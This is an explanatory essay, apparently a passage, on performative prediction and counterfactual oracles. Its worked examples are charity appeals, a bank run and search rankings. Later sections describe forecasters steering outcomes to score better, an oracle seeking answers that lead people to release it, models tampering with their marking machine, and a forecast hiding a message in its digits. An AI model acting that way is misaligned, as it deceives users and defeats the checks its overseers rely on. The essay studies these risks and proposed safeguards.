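PR(θ) = average of ℓ(Z; θ) when Z comes from D(θ)

A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk, with each model tested on the data that it brings about. It is *performatively stable* if no other model would do better on the data that this model brings about. If the loss is squared error, a stable forecast for the appeal is a fixed point.

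Suppose the charity runs many identical appeals every year and publishes the same forecast for all of them. Each year it replaces the forecast with last year's success rate. If it starts at 0.4, it will publish 0.5 the next year, then 0.55, then 0.575. Each round of retraining halves the remaining distance to 0.6.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model whenever ε < γ/β. The three constants are:

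- ε, the *sensitivity*, which limits how far the data can shift for each unit of change in the parameters;
- β, the *smoothness*, which limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the parameters or the data change;
- γ, the *strong convexity*, which is the least amount by which the loss must curve upwards around its minimum.

Roughly, people's reactions must be weak compared with how steeply the loss rises as the model moves away from the best one. Each round multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ. For the appeal with squared error, β and γ are both 2 and ε is 0.5, which gives the factor of one half.

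If any of the assumptions fails, retraining may never converge. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome responds to the prediction in essentially the same way as the contrary hotel guest does. A model refitted every morning to the guest's last breakfast would alternate between predicting porridge and prunes and be wrong every day.

The bank with three accurate forecasts also breaks the condition, because its depositors react too strongly. Retraining does settle in this case, but the forecast it settles on depends on the first one printed. If the newspaper first prints 0.52, later figures are 0.545, about 0.60, about 0.73 and then 0.95. If it first prints 0.48, the figures fall to 0.05. Oesterheld and colleagues count this arbitrariness in favour of such methods, because the model isn't selecting a fixed point to serve any goal. That is an advantage over a model that would select the fixed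 point where a bank run is likely, but retraining can still reach that point, as it does from 0.52.

### Reading the influence off two rounds

Retraining also produces evidence about how strongly people react. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) covers outcomes that are the sum of a stable part, which doesn't depend on the model, and a feedback part proportional to the prediction. For the appeal, the stable part is 0.3 and the feedback part is 0.5 times the prediction.

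Two rounds are enough to recover the feedback and the stable part. The charity's forecasts went from 0.4 to 0.5 and then to 0.55. The second step was half the size of the first, so the feedback is 0.5. Subtracting half of 0.4 from 0.5 leaves the stable part, 0.3. The fixed point is then 0.3/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6, which the charity can publish immediately. The calculation works only if the success rates are exact and donors react the same way each year. Hardt shows that, without further assumptions, it fails if the stable part or the feedback changes over time.

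Plain retraining does not converge if the strength of the feedback is 1 or more. His more surprising result is that a large enough penalty on large predictions restores convergence, however strong the positive feedback is. In his example of a video site that promotes whatever it predicts people will watch, the predictions end up proportional to the quality of the videos.

Proportional predictions are good enough for ranking videos, but not for telling donors the odds. If the penalty had the same weight as the squared error, retraining on the appeal would settle on a forecast of 0.2, and the appeal would then succeed 40 per cent of the time, twice as often as forecast. Even the ranking can be wrong if the site's promotion affects some videos more than others, because the predictions are then no longer proportional to quality.

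Hardt applies the same idea to language models trained partly on text that earlier models generated, with real text as the stable part. He works out when the original model's influence fades, and how keeping old generated text affects the speed. This offers an explanation of why such training can remain stable, although other researchers have found that repeated training on generated text can degrade models.

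### A forecaster that counts its own influence

Retraining treats last year's outcomes as given. A forecaster that foresees how donors will react can instead pick the announcement with the lowest expected error after they react.

If an event has probability R and the forecast is p, the expected squared error is

(p − R)² + R(1 − R)

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) uses this split to explain what goes wrong. The first term is the forecaster's miss. The second is the uncertainty in the event itself, which is greatest when the event has an even chance of happening and zero when the outcome is certain. If the forecast can't affect R, the forecaster can reduce only the miss, and does best by reporting what they believe. A rule with this property is called a *proper scoring rule*. But if R depends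 on p, the forecaster can also gain by making the event easier to predict.

| Announced forecast | Chance of success | Miss, squared | Uncertainty | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The expected penalty is 0.3 − 0.1p, so raising the forecast p always improves the score. The accurate forecast of 0.6 has an expected penalty of 0.24, while a forecast of 1 has a penalty of only 0.20, even though the appeal then fails one time in five.

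The logarithmic score, which is the basis of language-model training, penalizes false certainty more heavily. A forecaster who announces a probability of 1 risks an infinite penalty. But the best announcement is still inaccurate. For the appeal it is about 0.82, which produces a success rate of about 71 per cent.

In this case the exaggeration at least helps the village. Suppose another appeal starts from a weaker position, with R(p) = 0.1 + 0.5p. Its accurate forecast is 0.2, which has an expected squared error of 0.16. A forecast of 0 has an expected squared error of only 0.10, because the score rewards forecasts that make the outcome more predictable, whether that outcome is success or failure. A forecaster that minimises squared error would therefore show donors a forecast of 0, which halves the appeal's chance of success from 20 per cent to 10.

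The bank example shows that accuracy does not protect against this. Printing a failure probability of 0.05 has the same expected squared error as printing 0.95, which is 0.0475, so the two forecasts score equally well even though the bank probably survives after the first and probably fails after the second. If a run made failure 97 per cent likely instead of 95, the forecast that starts the run would score best, and it would be perfectly accurate.

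The bank's other accurate forecast, 0.5, has the highest expected squared error of any figure the newspaper could print. Perdomo proves more generally that a predictor can be calibrated, so that events it calls 50 per cent likely happen half the time, and pass far more demanding checks of the same kind, yet have the greatest possible performative risk. When people react to predictions, aiming for accuracy is therefore a different goal from aiming for low error.

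### How far the best-scoring forecast can miss

Oesterheld and colleagues show that switching to a different proper scoring rule does not fix this in general. A scoring rule is strictly proper if only the honest report gets the best expected score when the forecast has no influence on the outcome. For any such rule and any fixed point strictly between 0 and 1, they can construct a response function that has only that fixed point and under which some other forecast scores better. This is true even when people react weakly to the forecast.

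If a smooth response function is drawn at random, under fairly mild conditions, the probability that the best-scoring forecast is also a fixed point is zero, leaving aside forecasts of 0 and 1. Moving a forecast slightly away from a fixed point introduces a small error, but the penalty for that error is much smaller still. The move also changes the probability of the outcome, and if it makes the outcome slightly more predictable, the resulting gain in score outweighs the penalty.

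The exceptions are cases where the nudge has no such effect. Near 0.05 and 0.95 the bank's depositors don't react to small changes, so fixed points score best there. With squared error, a fixed point at 0.5 can also score best if people react weakly, because a small move in either direction makes little difference to an even chance. A forecast of 1 that makes an event certain has no error.

For squared error and two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues' limit on the miss is simple. The gap between the announced probability and the resulting one is at most

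L × |p − 0.5|

where L is the steepest slope of the response function. For the appeal this allows a miss of up to 0.25, and the actual miss is 0.20. So a forecaster with little influence can't be far wrong. If L is 0.05, the miss can't exceed 2.5 percentage points.

When there are only two outcomes, a scoring rule can make the miss as small as we like, provided we know a limit on L. Such rules are exponential, so the reward for precision grows enormously from one end of the probability scale to the other. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one half. They prove that any rule with the same guarantee must have stakes this uneven, and they expect that a model trained on one would be poor at predicting the probabilities that carry little reward. The rule would still favour either the highest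 or the lowest of several fixed points. In the bank example, the developer would have to make sure it favoured the lowest.

With three or more outcomes, even this is impossible. Whatever score the developer uses, some response functions will make the best-scoring forecast miss by an amount that grows at least in proportion to L when L is small. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes and a quadratic score, the average distance between the forecast probabilities and the true ones was 0.100. This is a straight-line distance across all five probabilities, so the error in any one of them is usually smaller. The response functions were random and linear, so the figure indicates how common the problem is in a toy model and is not an estimate for real forecasts.

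Oesterheld and colleagues offer a better alternative, which is to change the learning process. If the developer holds the outcome fixed while adjusting the forecast, then repeats this with new outcomes, the model isn't rewarded for changing the outcome. Retraining works this way, as does gradient descent on each new batch of data. A prediction market, where people bet on the outcome and the price serves as the forecast, comes close to a fixed point if each trader is too small to move the price much.

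### Two forecasters in competition

Another approach is to make a separate forecast for each action people might take. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, a forecast of many Covid cases leads a government to impose social distancing, which prevents the cases. If the government always responds this way to a high forecast and does nothing after a low one, no single forecast is right. But a pair of forecasts, many cases without distancing and few with it, is right whatever the government does.

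This works when the forecast affects the outcome only through the action. It is much better suited to a government making a single decision than to a fundraising appeal, where the forecast influences hundreds of separate donors.

It also gives the forecaster a new way to cheat. Suppose a charity can raise its money through a concert, with a 0.5 chance of success, or a raffle, with a 0.25 chance. It asks for a forecast of each and chooses the option with the higher one. If the forecaster is honest, the charity chooses the concert, and the forecaster's expected squared error is 0.25. If the forecaster falsely gives the concert a 0.2 chance, the charity chooses the raffle, and the expected error falls to about 0.19. Nobody discovers the lie, because the concert never takes place. The numbers come from a 2010 paper by Othman and Sandholm, who proved that no scoring rule for a single forecaster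 can fix this if it treats all outcomes alike and the decision-maker always picks the option with the best forecast.

Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, gets round their result by using at least two forecasters and scoring each one relative to the others:

score of forecaster i = i's own score on the chosen action − average score of the other forecasters on it

The scores always add up to zero. If one forecaster steers the charity towards the easy-to-predict raffle, the rivals find it just as easy to predict, so the forecaster gains no advantage.

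Hudson combines this with an "optimistic" decision rule, under which the charity takes the most favourable forecast for each option and then chooses the best option. If one forecaster lies about the concert and the other is honest, the charity still holds the concert, and the liar expects to lose 0.09 points to the rival. If both lie, the charity holds the raffle and each expects zero, but either could gain 0.09 by switching to the truth, so both lying is not an equilibrium. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the best action and all the forecasters are honest about it. They also have no incentive to lie about the actions not taken. He also proves that, among rules that treat outcomes and forecasters alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this, and he infers that the incentive for honesty is very unlikely to arise by accident.

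The assumptions are strong. All the forecasters know the true probabilities, and each takes the others' answers as given. The decision-maker has to follow the rule even when the forecasters disagree, which can mean ignoring a pessimistic forecaster who may be right. The options must also be specific enough. For example, if a professor asks only which restaurant to go to, a forecaster can still influence what he orders by predicting that he won't enjoy his meal.

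The assumption that each forecaster treats the others' predictions as fixed may be the hardest to meet with AI systems. Under zero-sum scoring, two copies of a model that always gave the same answer would both score zero whatever they said, so they would lose nothing by lying. Training can avoid this by treating the copy's answer as a constant when it updates the model. Hudson did this in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. Without zero-sum scoring, the model became accurate about the actions it steered people towards and much less accurate about the rest, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, accuracy rose across all the actions. Zero-sum training also removed steering from a model that had already learned it. Hudson hasn't tested the method on real data.

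Boeken and colleagues propose a remedy that needs only one forecaster. It scores only the squared gap between the forecast and the true chance, leaving out the event's uncertainty. The accurate forecast for the appeal would then get a penalty of 0, and announcing certainty would get 0.04. The scorer doesn't know the true chance, but can estimate the squared gap without bias from at least two outcomes under the same forecast. A village with one hall to repair has only one outcome, so it couldn't make this estimate. For the bank, all three accurate forecasts would get a perfect score.

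### How far a search engine steers clicks

This matters in practice only if predictions noticeably change outcomes, as search rankings do. A search engine's ranking is in effect a prediction of what the user will find useful, and *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured how much the ranking itself affects what people click on.

Researchers built a browser extension that randomly rearranged search results before the user saw them. Between September 2023 and January 2024 it recorded 56,971 clicks by 85 people, almost all of them on Google. Moving the top result down one place reduced its share of clicks from 43 to 24 per cent. When it moved down two places, it lost more than half its clicks, which is close to what the European Commission had found in the UK during its case against Google. On searches that normally showed a shopping box, moving the top result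 down one place in the presence of advertisements and shopping boxes reduced its clicks by 66 per cent, though those searches made up only 3.2 per cent of the data.

The researchers contacted participants personally or by email, so the participants may not be typical. But the extension assigned the arrangements at random, so it is hard to attribute the effect to anything but the order. Advertising shows a smaller effect in the same direction. *Performative Power*, a 2022 paper that introduced the measure behind this experiment, draws on earlier data in which moving an advertisement from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per showing, an increase of 21 per cent.

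Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks on average. If a search engine had used clicks to measure quality, the clicks would therefore have appeared to confirm any ranking the researchers tried. All of these rankings were close to what Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call performatively stable. Yet the results did differ in quality. Google's own first choice got more clicks in first place than its second or third choice did when the extension moved it there. This difference is the kind of stable part that Hardt's method looks for, but the researchers had to change the order to separate it from the effect of position.

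The same is true of forecasts. In *Actions Have Consequences*, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) propose giving different predictions to different groups and testing whether their outcomes differ. They find that the test often works, but that some settings have too few cases to detect an effect. If half the charities like ours published 0.4 and the other half 0.8, their success rates would be 50 and 70 per cent. By the usual formula, an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference would require roughly 90 appeals in each half. If donors reacted a tenth as strongly, it would require nearly 10,000 in each half. Some of the charities would also have to publish forecasts they knew to be wrong.

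Even a clear result may not carry over to other people. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) ask what the reactions of an app's existing users to its predictions reveal about future users. In the worst case, the sampled users fulfil the predictions while the wider population does the opposite. The researchers prove limits on the resulting error and find a trade-off between changing the world with predictions and learning from it.

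### Language models as forecasters

Nobody seems to have measured how much language models' forecasts influence the outcomes they predict. In the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu and colleagues (2026) note that published forecasts can affect outcomes in markets, but conclude that existing evaluations "do not yet establish reflexive effects". Some of the tests replay old market data, where a model's forecast can't move the price. At least one test that might show such effects has been designed but has no results yet. This lack of evidence doesn't show that the effect is small.

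Most current training gives a model little opportunity to learn to steer outcomes with its forecasts. If developers use questions that have already been resolved, the outcome came before the forecast, so the forecast can't affect it. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) states the standard view that proper scoring rules such as squared error give forecasters an incentive to report their true beliefs. This is correct for past events, but not if developers train a model on live questions, publish its forecasts and reward it when the events resolve, because a published forecast that made its event more predictable would then earn more reward.

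Hudson lists other ways steering could arise. A model might search through possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score. Companies might keep only the forecasting systems with the best records, which would favour systems that steer, even if nobody had trained them to. Or a model trained only on historical data might keep optimizing for a good score once it is in use and detects that people are listening to its forecasts.

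Steering might be hard to notice because it can look like overconfidence, as when a forecaster announces certainty for appeals that succeed 80 per cent of the time. Xu and colleagues report that leading models are overconfident on prediction markets, and more so when they reason at length, but there is no sign that this is steering. To tell the two apart, testers could ask for the same forecast twice, once for publication and once in private. An overconfident model should be too extreme both times, whereas a steering model should give the appeal 0.4 in private and a much higher figure in public.

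### Grading after the event

One could train a forecaster by having the informed judge mark each answer once the outcome is known. She knows everything relevant by then, so her marks contain no mistakes. But the answer helped bring about that outcome, so her marks reward the forecaster for influencing the outcome as well as for predicting it accurately.

This happens even if the system gives only honest answers. Suppose it can answer only "yes" or "no" about the weaker appeal, where R(p) = 0.1 + 0.5p, and donors treat these answers as forecasts of 1 and 0. The appeal then succeeds 60 per cent of the time after a "yes" and fails 90 per cent of the time after a "no". As with the original appeal, both answers count as honest because each makes the result it predicts more likely than not. But the judge marks "no" right more often than "yes", so training on her marks produces a system that answers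 "no". Appeals that would usually have succeeded after a "yes" now usually fail, and the judge can't identify any answer as dishonest.

She could avoid rewarding predictability by marking the gap between the published forecast and the chance of success it produced, instead of marking the forecast against the result. For the original appeal, only a forecast of 0.6 would get full marks. To do this she must know that chance, which a single success or failure doesn't reveal. To say what a different forecast would have done, she would also need to know how donors would have reacted to it, which she couldn't learn even from a full account of how the appeal ended. Alternatively, the developer could let her mark only answers that nobody had read, which removes both their influence and the reward for it.

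## Asking about a world where the answer is never read: the counterfactual oracle

A forecaster can steer events only through the people who read its forecasts. In Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), a forecasting system meant to be as accurate as possible ends up interfering with the world. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* summarises the worries in the story, including stocks that rise or fall because the system predicts they will, and a gradual push towards a more predictable world.

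Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose rewarding an oracle only when nobody reads its answer. An *oracle* here is an AI whose only action is to answer questions. They assume, as a worst case, that it is arbitrarily intelligent, that it would gain most by escaping from its confinement, and that at least one answer it could give would lead people to release it. Their *counterfactual oracle* has no reason to look for such an answer.

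### How the reward works

Each question goes through four steps:

1. Somebody asks about F, a quantity that a machine can measure later, and the oracle produces an answer o.
2. A random draw decides, usually with a small probability, whether to hide the answer. Hiding it is called an *erasure*, written E.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down immediately with a reward of zero, and people read the answer afterwards.
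4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automated system stores it, waits for the outcome, and rewards the oracle according to how close the answer was.

The reward is therefore

R = I_E × S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, and S is a proper scoring rule.

The oracle gains nothing by influencing its readers. If anyone reads the answer, there was no erasure, so the reward is zero. If there was an erasure, nobody reads the answer, so it cannot affect the outcome. In symbols, E(F | E, o) = E(F | E) for every answer o, where E(F | E) is the expected value of F given an erasure. The oracle can therefore increase its reward only by being more accurate about erased occasions, and its best answer is o = E(F | E).

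*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) shows the same thing with a *twin network*, a diagram that places the actual world beside a counterfactual one where nobody reads the answer. Only the counterfactual world has an arrow leading to the reward. Building such a system doesn't require a definition of manipulation, which would be hard to write. According to a commenter in *problems with counterfactual oracles*, the approach removes the reward that manipulation tends to bring, without breaking manipulation down into its causes.

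The argument requires the draw to be independent of the answer. With squared error, for example, the best possible score is zero, so an oracle that could influence the draw would do best by avoiding erasure. The argument also requires an automated marking system that the oracle can't manipulate, which Armstrong and O'Rourke assume.

### The village hall and 26 invented companies

The village hall appeal has a 40 per cent chance of success if nobody publishes a forecast, and a chance of 0.3 + 0.5p if the charity publishes p. An ordinary forecaster that minimises squared error announces that success is certain. On erased occasions the chance stays at 0.4 whatever the forecast, so exaggeration is expensive:

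| Forecast | Expected squared error if donors read it | Expected squared error after an erasure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The counterfactual oracle therefore answers 0.4, which is right when nobody reads it. When the charity publishes 0.4, the chance rises to 0.5, so the forecast is ten percentage points too low whenever somebody uses it.

If the organisers noticed this and published 0.5 instead, they would only start a series of corrections that ends at 0.6. Changing the wording is simpler. "Without this forecast, the appeal would have had a 40 per cent chance" remains true after donors read it, although they may still react to it.

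Armstrong and O'Rourke ran a small experiment of this kind. They trained a simple neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecasts, the companies would earn 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If investors did see a company's forecast, it earned 70 per cent of that profit plus 60 per cent of the forecast. So a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 if investors saw a forecast of 6.

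The network learned only from erased occasions, and its error fell to zero on those but not on public forecasts. By the experiment's formula, a perfectly trained oracle's public forecasts are too low by 30 per cent of the undisturbed profit. For the company that would otherwise earn 6, an accurate public forecast would be 10.5. The experiment confirms that the reward works as the algebra predicts, but the network was far too simple to try to manipulate anyone.

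### Which questions are about the unread world

Whether 0.4 is a good answer depends on what the asker intends to do with it.

| Question | What the oracle predicts | Is this what the asker needs? |
|---|---|---|
| Will the vault be unguarded tonight? | What happens if the owner gets no warning | Yes, because the owner can still send a guard |
| Which pupils will drop out? | Who drops out if the school sees no prediction | Yes, if the school is deciding whom to help |
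| Will the appeal reach its target? | The result if donors see no forecast | Not if the organisers will publish the forecast and need to know whether to book a builder |
| How likely is the bank to fail once the newspaper prints your answer? | The risk if the newspaper prints nothing | No |
| Will this treatment work? | The result of whatever doctors do after an erasure | Only if they give the treatment on those occasions |

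The counterfactual oracle is best suited to giving warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask an oracle to identify future risks want self-defeating predictions. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of predictions that people read would have a reason to avoid such warnings.

The last row comes from Armstrong and O'Rourke. If doctors use a treatment only when the oracle recommends it, nobody gets the treatment when the oracle's answer is erased, and the automated system has nothing to measure. The same is true of any plan that people would carry out only because they read it.

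Armstrong's later post *Predicting perverse donors* gives a case where an accurate public forecast is much less useful than one that nobody reads. A rich donor has written a cheque for £1,000,000 and asks the charity to predict the gift. Whatever amount the charity names, the donor gives £1 less. The only accurate prediction is £0, and the charity then gets nothing. If the donor gives £1 more instead, up to a limit of £2,000,000, the only accurate prediction is £2,000,000. The charity can't learn from either figure that the donor originally meant to give £1,000,000.

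A counterfactual oracle would predict £1,000,000 for both donors. If the charity told the first donor this, it would get £999,999, so the prediction would be wrong by £1. Requiring the prediction to be exactly right even after the donor hears it would lose the charity that £999,999.

Armstrong admits that such donors are implausible, and that most donations aren't so sensitive to predictions. He worries more about predictions that give people new ideas. Suppose a profitable company asks an AI to forecast next year's profit, and the AI answers zero. The owner may give up and close the company, which would make the forecast true. With a counterfactual oracle, a forecast of zero would at least mean that the company was heading for trouble before the owner read the forecast.

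His strangest example is a profit forecast of £192,116,518,914.20. Split into numbers and converted to letters of the alphabet, the digits spell "SUPERINT", a hint that the company should build a superintelligence, which might then earn exactly that sum. If the answer were erased, nobody would see the hint, so the figure would be a terrible forecast.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose a *low-bandwidth oracle* for cases where people must read the answer. It chooses from a short list of answers that people believe are safe, and receives its reward after they have read its choice. They recommend it for questions they call *top answer preserving*, where hearing the answer doesn't change which answer is best.

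The appeal fails this test. If the answer is not announced, the chance of success is 40 per cent, so "no" is the better answer. If donors hear the answer, "yes" is right 80 per cent of the time and "no" 70 per cent, so an oracle rewarded for being right would say "yes". Armstrong and O'Rourke think the worst questions to ask are those where the oracle can make an unlikely result likely by naming it.

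### What erasure leaves out

Crispin Wright's provisional biconditional equates verdict and fact only where the test conditions hold, so it implies nothing about the chameleon in the dark. The oracle's reward similarly makes its answer match the outcome only where nobody reads the answer. Both approaches prevent the change from producing a wrong result, but they leave open what happens in the situation people care about. Applying the oracle's answer to the actual world requires the further assumption that publishing it would make no difference, which is true for the diamond but not for the appeal.

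A developer can choose at any time to erase the oracle's answer before anyone reads it, then train the system on what actually happens. This gives the oracle a clear advantage over the idealized judge, for whom Wright's conditions would never hold.

Erasure is less useful for questions about the asker's beliefs. Suppose a woman taking a drug asks, "Will I still think the drug is safe next month?" Erasure works if she wants to know what she will think if nobody warns her. An erased answer doesn't change her beliefs, so the oracle can correctly predict that she will still think the drug is safe.

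"Am I mistaken about the drug?" is harder, because someone has to mark the answer. After an erasure the woman is still mistaken, so "yes" is correct. But if she marks it herself, she will mark it as wrong, because she can't see her mistake. If she reads the trial records first, she will no longer be mistaken, and will again mark "yes" as wrong unless she remembers to judge her earlier self. Hiding the oracle's answer from her solves neither problem. The mark would have to be based on two separate sources, the trial records for the drug and a questionnaire for her belief, and the questionnaire must not give away the results. With both sources, a dated question such as "Was I mistaken at noon on Tuesday?" needs no erasure, because reading the answer cannot change what she believed on Tuesday.

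For preferences, the oracle predicts what people will want if no one reads its answer. It would predict that the beekeeper will read the encyclopedia. Carroll and colleagues' "natural shifts" rule uses the same baseline and has the same weakness, since what people would want without the AI may still be bad for them.

### People who notice the erasure

People may react to the erasure itself. A commenter on Armstrong's post observes that the approach requires people not to "act too strangely" when they find themselves in the world where the answer is never read.

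Suppose donors expect a forecast every spring, and one year there is none. If they know that forecasts are erased only at random, they have no reason to infer anything from its absence. But if the charity erases 1 forecast in 100 at random and suppresses 20 others because they look bad, a donor who sees no forecast can be about 95 per cent sure that the charity is hiding bad news. Donations then fall after every erasure, and the oracle learns to predict the lower figure. The charity can prevent this by never suppressing forecasts, or by not telling donors that it has asked for one until it publishes the answer.

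Organisers who lose an answer will also be tempted to ask another oracle, which Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid. The charity's appeal shows why. If the charity keeps asking identical oracles until an answer is not erased, and then publishes that answer, each oracle predicting what happens if its own answer is erased has to predict the effect of a later oracle's published answer. Since they all give the same answer o, the only consistent one satisfies o = 0.3 + 0.5o, which gives 0.6, the same fixed point as before. For the bank, repeated asking would bring back all three accurate forecasts.

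### Erasures that are too rare

If the developer erases one answer in a hundred, the oracle gets feedback only on that one. Erasing answers more often would speed up its training, but more answers would be lost, and losing some of them can be harmful. On a night when the answer is erased, the vault's owner gets no warning and the thief takes the diamond. Few people would accept even a one per cent chance of losing a warning about an epidemic.

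Erasures can be rare without being unusual in other ways. Paul Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* describes a similar scheme, in which the developer randomly chooses cases for training after the system has dealt with them. Wei Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* connects this scheme to counterfactual oracles. In supervised learning, a system learns from examples with correct answers attached. Dai describes a counterfactual oracle as a supervised learner that never stops learning, has no influence on the correct answers, and can't predict which cases will become training examples. An erasure means that the current case has been randomly selected for training.

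Christiano, whom Dai quotes, argues that a system that can't predict the draw can't behave differently on the cases that count. This is a strong reply to the worry that the oracle will be honest only when it is being marked. The outcomes still differ, though, because the appeal succeeds 40 per cent of the time after an erasure and 50 per cent after publication. The argument also helps little with a new kind of crisis that has never come up on an erased occasion. Dai expects continued learning to correct for such changes eventually, but warns that the oracle might perform very badly in the meantime.

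*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* avoids wasting answers by erasing them only in the "planning world", the model the system uses to work out what to say. Real people can then read every answer, so they never react to a missing one. But this also means there are no real cases of an unread answer whose outcomes could be used to check the system's answers. An answer's accuracy therefore depends on how well the system models a world without it.

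### Other oracles that people still read

When one oracle's answer is erased, people can still read the answers of other oracles. A commenter on Dai's post imagines several groups that each build a counterfactual oracle to predict the stock market. If ten oracles each independently erase one answer in a hundred, all ten answers will be erased together about once in a hundred billion billion questions. The rest of the time, each oracle learns from a market that other oracles have moved. The commenter fears that the oracles would eventually learn manipulative predictions from one another.

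The groups could share a random draw, so that all their oracles' answers are erased at once. One company with many copies of the same model could do this easily, as long as it erases the answer for every user who asks the question. Rival investors have less reason to agree, since each would profit from being the only one with a forecast that day.

### A model that learned to want something else

Training produces a model that scored well on erased occasions, but it doesn't guarantee that the model is trying to do what the formula rewards. Dai lists this among several remaining problems. Another is that the oracle might start giving answers to suit a hostile government or AI that it expects to take control of its marking. Dai thinks Armstrong and O'Rourke are wrong or misleading when they call their designs "both safe and useful".

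In the comments, Alex Turner points out that the marking system is a physical machine that a capable model might tamper with. One model might minimise the real distance between its answer and the outcome, and another the number the machine records. They behave identically until there is a chance to tamper, so the developer can't tell them apart by their answers in training. Dai adds that even a model that minimises the real distance might do so by changing the outcome. The developer needs a model that acts as if it had no influence on the outcome even when it does, which Dai calls "a rather unnatural kind of agent".

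A model might also optimize for its scores on later questions. The reward formula gives no reward for influencing the people who read the current answer, but those readers help to shape the world in which later erasures happen. For example, an oracle could discourage a charity from attempting anything uncertain, to make the charity's later appeals easier to predict. Dai replies that gradient descent on one question at a time should push the model away from sacrificing accuracy now for better scores later. Another commenter is less reassured, because training may more easily find a model that ignores the boundary between questions.

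### Scientist AI and the effects of its own predictions

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a more recent proposal, a "Scientist AI" meant to predict both what happens if its answer is never read and what happens if it is published. It develops causal theories to explain data and uses them to compute the probabilities of answers to questions. It is meant to have no goals, and its only actions are computing those probabilities.

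A system without goals can still start a bank run if a newspaper prints its forecast. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) address this in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They train a predictor on a fixed set of data. Developers may not use anything that happens after people start using its predictions to reward it, penalise it or choose which version to keep. The paper calls such training *consequence-invariant*. Developers may add later outcomes to the data for a new predictor, but only as ordinary observations.

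The predictor treats a published forecast as an intervention in the world, written "do". For the appeal, a perfect predictor would give these answers:

- Q(success | do(no prediction)) = 0.4
- Q(success | do(forecast = 0.4)) = 0.5
- Q(success | do(forecast = 0.6)) = 0.6

The first is the counterfactual oracle's answer, and the others are points on the response function. Separate software, the *scaffold*, decides what to publish. It looks for a forecast q that satisfies

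q = Q(y | x, do(forecast = q))

where y is the event and x is the context. For the appeal, this gives 0.6. If no forecast satisfies the equation, the scaffold can choose one that comes as close as possible, though for the contrary hotel guest even that one would be badly wrong.

If several forecasts satisfy it, the scaffold must choose by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as preferring the forecast that makes harm least likely. The scaffold also has a *guardrail*, which compares the log-odds of harm after publishing with the log-odds after publishing nothing, where the log-odds of a probability p are the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Suppose the bank has a 0.05 chance of failing if the newspaper prints nothing. Printing 0.95 would raise the log-odds of failure by about 5.9, and printing 0.5 would raise them by about 2.9. Printing 0.05 would leave them unchanged, so a guardrail with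 a strict enough threshold would allow only that forecast of the three.

This is better than letting a scoring rule choose, because people can see and dispute the criterion. But it doesn't remove the choice, and no comparable criterion would settle which of two accurate election forecasts to publish. Bengio and colleagues also assume that saying nothing is the cautious option, and note that cases where silence is also risky need separate analysis.

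They give a toy example of what consequence-invariance prevents. A marker moves one step at a time, left or right along a line, and the chance of a step to the right equals the announced forecast, as long as the forecast is between 25 and 75 per cent. Every forecast in that range is accurate, so a predictor could steer the marker without making an error. Consequence-invariance requires the predictor to treat left and right as mirror images. If it favours steps to the right when the marker is at −2, it must favour steps to the left equally strongly at +2. It therefore can't steer the marker to +5 from every starting point, since that would mean favouring the right at both −2 and +2. But it could still steer the marker to zero, because that target is its own mirror image. How much this protects us in the real world depends on how many such symmetries the world has.

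*AI Safety* (2026) describes the design as removing the predictor's incentives to manipulate people. Bengio and colleagues are more cautious, noting that their rules forbid any explicit reward for influence but that training could still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. They prove that the probability of this is at most C × R, where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training starts, at any level of training error, and C limits how much training can increase that share. They argue that both numbers should be small, because a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Neither number can be computed directly in practice, and the proof assumes that the limit C exists.

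The work is theoretical, with empirical tests left to the future. Its authors suggest giving the predictor practice by setting up toy situations where predictions affect outcomes and adding the results to its data. Much depends on whether that practice carries over to real audiences, because the safety theorem does not cover unintentional errors. If the predictor misjudged the depositors and the newspaper printed 0.4, the bank's chance of failing would rise from 5 to 27.5 per cent.
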